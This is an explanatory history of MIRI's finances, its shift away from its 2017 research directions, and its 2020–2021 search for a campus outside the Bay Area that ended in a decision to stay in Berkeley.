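MIRI's December 2019 fundraiser aimed for $1 million and raised $601,120 from about 260 donors, down from $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017. A fifth of the 2019 total came in one minute during a Facebook matching event.

MIRI's review of the campaign listed eight possible causes, only one of which was the secrecy that some donors had complained about. Other donors had said they were waiting for the price of ether, a cryptocurrency, to recover. The totals also depended heavily on one to four large donors each year, and this time nobody gave more than $100,000. MIRI did not know how much each cause had mattered, so the result is weak evidence that secrecy was costing it money.

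The shortfall soon mattered much less. That spring, MIRI (2020) announced a two-year grant of $7,703,750 from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Together with the remaining $1.06 million or so from a 2019 grant, this gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its expected budget. When Open Philanthropy made an earlier grant, it had aimed to cover about half.

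A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy added that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as it had before. The record sum is therefore little evidence of whether the private research was going well.

Open Philanthropy had expected $1.46 million of the grant to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. In *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, Holden Karnofsky (2019) had announced that Delo would initially provide around $5 million a year for Open Philanthropy to grant to work on humanity's long-term future. US authorities then filed charges against BitMEX and several people involved with it, including Delo, and the news broke on 1 October 2020, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Operations update on donations* (2020). Open Philanthropy abandoned the partnership and later added a note to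 Karnofsky's post saying it had never received any money from Delo. Moskovitz and Tuna covered the full amount, so MIRI's grant stayed the same size.

The other grants and large gifts that MIRI announced in 2020 were much smaller:

| Donor | Amount | When MIRI announced it |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $300,000 (MIRI had expected $600,000) | Spring |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $100,000 | Spring |
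| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $340,000 | May |
| Anonymous donor | About $275,000, in euros | May |
| Another anonymous donor | About $265,000, in euros | June |
| Anonymous returning donor | $246,435 | October |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $563,000 | December |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists $543,000 for MIRI, all of it from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. That is $20,000 less than the figure in the last row. The fund warned that it might add grants to the list later, which could explain the difference.

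Bourgon summarized the year's support as $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else, which adds up to about $6.4 million. The $1.1 million looks slightly low, since the remaining gifts in the table come to nearly $1.2 million. Bourgon may have left out some or all of the Berkeley grant because MIRI had already counted on it when estimating its reserves in 2019.

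MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, about $1 million more than this income. A year earlier, Bourgon had projected spending between $6.4 million and $7.4 million, with a best guess of $6.8 million. Most of the spending above that guess went to relocating staff and COVID-19 precautions.

MIRI had enough money to cover the gap. It began 2020 with enough cash for 1.2 to 1.4 years of spending, and a yearly review of AI safety charities estimated that MIRI had about $13.4 million in cash and pledges at the end of 2020, or around two years of spending. Bourgon expected MIRI to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. Its 2019 plan was to keep increasing spending as the research team grew.

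### The cancelled fundraiser

In its October newsletter, MIRI announced a fundraiser that would run from 29 November to 2 January. The dates spanned two tax years, which would give donors more flexibility after that year's temporary changes to US tax law. MIRI cancelled the fundraiser in its November newsletter without giving a reason. It said it would still take part in Facebook's matching event and accept donations, and it promised a retrospective within a few weeks.

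Bourgon explained the decision in December. The research programme was in transition, and MIRI had already received strong support that year, so it would wait to make its case to donors until its plans were more solid. A large grant it already had made waiting easier. The timing suggests that MIRI's leaders gave up on the 2017 directions, or at least became much less sure of them, between late October and late November, but neither Soares nor Bourgon said when this happened.

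The admission did not deter large donors for long, if it did at all. In May 2021, MIRI announced $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor and $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum (*Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, 2021). The investor limited MIRI to spending $2.5 million of the gift a year until 2025, when the remaining $5.6 million would become available. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that year either (MIRI, 2021).

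### Reactions

The yearly review of charities came out just before the strategy update. Its author had been impressed by MIRI's research in the past but found the organisation very hard to evaluate, because many of its researchers published little or nothing. On 25 December, the author added a note about the update, describing the abandoned work as "fundamental agent foundation 'deconfusion'" and leaving readers to decide what the news meant.

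That description was easy to misread because "agent foundations" was also MIRI's name for its older mathematical research on reasoning and decision-making, which it had not abandoned. *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations*, a question on LessWrong, started from a similar reading, that MIRI had apparently given up on its "current mainline approach to understanding agency", and asked what else people might try.

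Bensinger replied that MIRI was scaling back the research directions it had begun in 2017 but continuing its work on agent foundations and embedded agency. The questioner had used the term more broadly, to cover any attempt at a basic understanding of agency, and reworded the post. Bensinger's account is consistent with the agent foundations team staying the same size in 2021 and 2022, although MIRI didn't try to expand it.

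One person who answered the question disagreed with the premise of the failed programme. They proposed working out how neural networks function, then using that theory to align them or to design an alternative that is easier to align. This seemed more promising to them than building foundations from scratch, because neural networks already perform something like intelligent optimization and researchers only have to find out why. Soares had bet that such systems would remain too opaque to align in practice. The failure of MIRI's alternative does not show which of them was right, since both approaches could fail.

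### What MIRI did next

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans, supporting its existing research on a smaller scale and writing up its views on the danger from AI. In 2023, it made policy and communications its main priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI said it had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, while the public and policymakers had responded to its warnings better than it expected. Bourgon, by then the chief executive, published the new strategy with a footnote in which Lisa Thiergart dissented, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its tax return for 2024, still states the mission MIRI gave in 2017. MIRI took in $1.53 million and spent $6.51 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Machine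 Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. In 2025, it ran a public fundraiser again.

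## The pandemic move and the search for a place outside the Bay Area

Many of MIRI's researchers spent most of 2020 outside Berkeley. In March, after the COVID-19 pandemic made its office unusable, MIRI largely moved its operations to more rural areas and began to rely more on remote work. Many researchers joined quarantine groups, whose members lived and worked together.

MIRI tried out new ways of working in 2020, and reported in its December strategy update that many researchers in the quarantine groups had found "surprisingly large benefits" in living somewhere quieter with several colleagues. They felt they got feedback sooner, ran more experiments on the questions that mattered most, and changed direction more often as a result. The biggest such change was the move away from the 2017 research directions.

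MIRI compared the groups to research retreats. Before the pandemic, its staff had noticed that small retreats for alignment researchers, or for people in effective altruism (a movement to find the most effective ways to help others), led to an unusual number of productive conversations. MIRI accepted that much of a retreat's energy comes from being new and short, but suspected that there were other reasons too. It hoped to create a workplace that felt like a retreat every day.

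The evidence for these benefits comes from staff describing their own work. MIRI published no measure of output and had no comparison group. It said that "a sizable subset" of the research team had found good changes to make, but didn't say what the rest thought. The new arrangement also changed several things at once. If research did speed up, the cause may have been living with colleagues rather than living in the countryside, and a shared house in Berkeley might have worked as well. Frequent changes of direction are also hard to interpret, because researchers whose main project is failing will probably change direction often wherever they live. But the experiment had run for about nine months by December, so novelty explains less of the effect than it would for a weekend retreat.

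### Why leave Berkeley?

MIRI's staff had been weighing a move out of the Bay Area for several years. The strategy update mentions the housing crisis "and other governance failures", the good and bad sides of the local culture, and the risk that conditions would suddenly get much worse.

Rob Bensinger had given more detail that autumn in a comment on LessWrong. His examples of sudden deterioration were a nuclear attack and a shift in how acceptable people find violence. He also listed the cost of living, air quality, and reliable electricity and internet access. He thought culture mattered because people copy those around them, which can make it easier or harder to be patient, ambitious or intellectually experimental.

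The pandemic made leaving easier because many of MIRI's staff had already gone. A group of colleagues and friends normally finds it hard to move because everyone has to go at about the same time. Bensinger was replying to mingyuan's *The rationalist community’s location problem* (2020), which made a similar argument about the rationalists, a community that formed around LessWrong and an interest in reasoning well. Many rationalists had settled in Berkeley, and a number of them worked on risks from AI. mingyuan, who worked for MIRI but wrote in a personal capacity, pointed out that people could now work remotely and get out of expensive leases, and that their friends had scattered anyway.

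House prices, however, were rising in most of the places MIRI considered. In spring 2021, a New Hampshire resident described the local property market as temporarily "crazy" because so many people had left Boston.

### From Toronto to Peekskill

In the autumn comment, Bensinger wrote that MIRI was "very seriously considering" a move to another country, most likely Canada, or to another part of the United States. The leading candidates were the Toronto area, New Hampshire and some other places in the northeastern United States. He said that MIRI had no concrete plans and might well stay in the Bay Area, but he was telling people about the possibility so that they would not choose where to live on the assumption that MIRI would stay.

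People who followed MIRI only through its newsletter did not hear about this. Bensinger opened the March issue with links to advice on COVID-19 but did not mention MIRI's move to the country that month. He also did not mention a possible relocation in the issues for February, April, May or July to October, or in MIRI's *November 2020 newsletter* (2020). The December issue linked to the strategy update without mentioning relocation. MIRI may not have mentioned the search because it had no decision to announce, but the March move had already happened.

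On 8 May, Bensinger (2021) wrote in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion*, "MIRI is moving (with high probability)!" He thought there was a good chance that MIRI would choose a place within six weeks. MIRI's five favourite places were now all in the United States. Toronto was no longer among the favourites, but Bensinger did not explain why.

Above all, MIRI wanted a place where researchers could think unusually clearly. It was looking for a campus, or buildings that could become one, on at least 20 acres and ideally more than 50. The site had to be quiet, close to nature, within driving distance of a city, and ready for researchers to start work in about six months. MIRI also wanted affordable housing, a relaxed and LGBTQ-friendly culture, jobs for partners, a low risk of political violence, and a government that was unlikely to turn against technologists. It preferred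 a high but stable tax rate to a low one that might rise sharply.

Few properties met these conditions. Blake Borgeson, a MIRI board member, and Alex Vermeer did most of the work of searching, which took hundreds of hours and narrowed a long list to 30 parts of the country. MIRI liked Madison, Wisconsin, but found nothing suitable for sale there that wasn't falling apart. Some of the best buildings elsewhere stood on tiny plots surrounded by neighbours. Large plots were also a problem because local rules usually allow only one main building per lot. MIRI would probably have had to get a 50-acre lot divided before building on it, and the authorities might have refused.

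MIRI found promising campuses near two towns:

| | Bellingham, Washington | Peekskill, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 90,000 | 24,000 |
| Nearest large cities | Seattle, 80–120 minutes by car; Vancouver, 65–165 minutes | New York City, 65–75 minutes by train or 60–120 by car |
| Campus | In a wet, quiet forest with walking trails | Beside forested hills, a couple of miles from the Appalachian Trail; needed less construction |
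| Town | Lively, with more restaurants and climbing gyms | Diverse and down to earth, with less to do |
| Climate | Mild, but sunny for only about 35% of possible hours | Colder winters and hotter summers |
| Links to the Bay Area | Direct flights to Oakland several times a week | Much further away |

Homes in Bellingham cost about 40% as much per square foot as homes in Berkeley. MIRI was more interested in being near New York than near Seattle or Vancouver. Bensinger imagined a chain of rationalist communities along the Hudson Valley railway, from very rural to very urban. The other three favourites were southern New Hampshire, the area around Austin, Texas, and Reno, Nevada, but MIRI had not found a good campus in any of them.

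Bensinger put the chance that MIRI would move to Bellingham, Peekskill or somewhere similar at about 50%. He assigned the other 50% to MIRI abandoning the idea of a campus and moving to offices in a city like Reno. Taken literally, these figures left no chance that MIRI would stay in the Bay Area. Six months earlier, a commenter who had moved there in 2016 to work for MIRI had given it an over 50% chance of staying.

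MIRI's researchers had liked the quarantine groups of 2020, whose members lived and worked in the same place. Under the campus plan, most staff would probably have lived in the town at first and commuted to the campus, so MIRI's favourable reports about those groups were only indirect evidence for the plan.

### Who would follow?

mingyuan had argued in a follow-up post in November 2020 that MIRI was giving too little weight to the community it would leave behind. By mingyuan's estimate, at least 400 rationalists had lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic. When mingyuan and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew, they could think of only five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire.

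This was one household's guess about other people's plans, made before MIRI had chosen a site, but mingyuan's larger argument did not depend on the exact number. MIRI recruited from the community, exchanged ideas with it, and shared a staff member with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. LessWrong relied on CFAR for much of its administration. Moving MIRI alone would therefore cut working ties as well as friendships, and moving all three organisations could break up the community that CFAR and LessWrong existed to support.

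mingyuan was also unconvinced that the countryside was safer. Rural areas can be politically polarised, and many people there own guns. If a city did become dangerous, someone with a car and a passport would probably have time to leave. mingyuan recommended staying in the Bay Area, with Boston as the second choice and Oxford as the third if the community had to leave the country. This was not out of fondness for the Bay Area, which mingyuan disliked more than most rationalists there did.

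The former Austin resident who had moved to work for MIRI replied that concentrating everyone in Berkeley had drawbacks too, and that communities in Boston, Seattle and New York might have been healthier if they had not lost so many members to it. The commenter also worried that the Bay Area would gradually become more hostile and that the community would have wasted its best chance to leave together. Neither side could test its view without a move, which would be hard to reverse if it failed.

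### Jobs, winters and ticks

After the May 2021 post, Asya Bergal worried that Bellingham and Peekskill were too far from major cities and that MIRI would struggle to hire good people. Bergal worked for Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest institutional funder, but was speaking personally. Bergal thought candidates with working partners were especially likely to turn MIRI down, since couples find two jobs more easily in a large metropolitan area. Someone replied that partners could work in New York City while the MIRI employee travelled out to Peekskill on nearly empty trains.

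People who knew the area thought that getting to the city would take longer than the 65–75 minutes on the timetable, which covered only the train ride to Grand Central station. One former resident of upstate New York estimated that the whole trip would take at least an hour and a half to two hours. Others replied that passengers can work or rest on a train, and that staff who worked in the country and went into the city for fun would avoid the rush hour. One of Bensinger's colleagues estimated that a hotel room in Manhattan every Saturday night would cost about $1,000 a month.

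Bellingham's winters worried people more than its distance from Seattle. From mid-November to mid-January, the sun sets at about 4:30 p.m. or earlier. One person who expected to move with MIRI had severe seasonal affective disorder (recurring winter depression) and estimated about a 40% chance of giving up and leaving within a year or two. That person had said fairly little about this to avoid complicating the decision. Bensinger liked rain and overcast days but suspected that short days made him less productive. At least one commenter found cloudy weather energising and long runs of sunshine oppressive.

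Peekskill's main drawback was Lyme disease, a tick-borne bacterial infection that can cause lasting symptoms. MIRI wanted its researchers to think while walking in the woods, where they could pick up ticks. Bensinger asked how common the disease was around Peekskill, how much tick checks and protective clothing reduced the risk, and how soon a vaccine might arrive. Local figures were hard to interpret because many cases go undiagnosed. A reader published a separate post about those figures the next day, but MIRI was still investigating the disease when it ended the search.

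Commenters warned that Austin, another candidate, was hot and hard to get around without a car. One wrote that Texas's new restrictions on abortion would be a serious obstacle to moving there. When another asked whether people could simply travel to a different state, a third answered that this would work for most planned abortions but not for a medical emergency late in pregnancy. New Hampshire, also a candidate, had enthusiastic supporters who praised its low taxes, tolerance and closeness to Boston, but MIRI did not end up with a campus there.

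### The decision to stay

On 28 June 2021, seven weeks after Bensinger's post, Borgeson, who had led the final months of the search, announced that MIRI would not leave the Bay Area unless a new reason to move came up. MIRI decided this mainly because it had become less sure of its strategy since the December update. It did not want to take on a large burden up front "based on a prediction" of what it would look like in two or five years.

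The two favourite sites had also become less attractive. MIRI increasingly thought that it would be isolated in Bellingham, and worried more about the dark winters. The area around Peekskill had some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country. Borgeson presented these as separate, background considerations. But MIRI already knew in December that its strategy was unsettled, and still thought in May that a move was highly likely. MIRI may have taken months to see the consequences of that uncertainty, as Borgeson's account suggests, or the problems with the two sites may have mattered more than he thought. An outsider cannot tell how much each contributed.

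Lack of money is an unlikely explanation, since MIRI had announced its two large cryptocurrency gifts five days after Bensinger's post.

MIRI didn't buy a campus and remains in Berkeley, but it kept part of the 2020 experiment. For the following year, it planned to put less emphasis on working from Berkeley and expected some staff to live elsewhere. MIRI had been sensible to be cautious about predicting its own future, because two years later it made policy and communications its priorities. A secluded campus designed for researchers would have suited that work less well.
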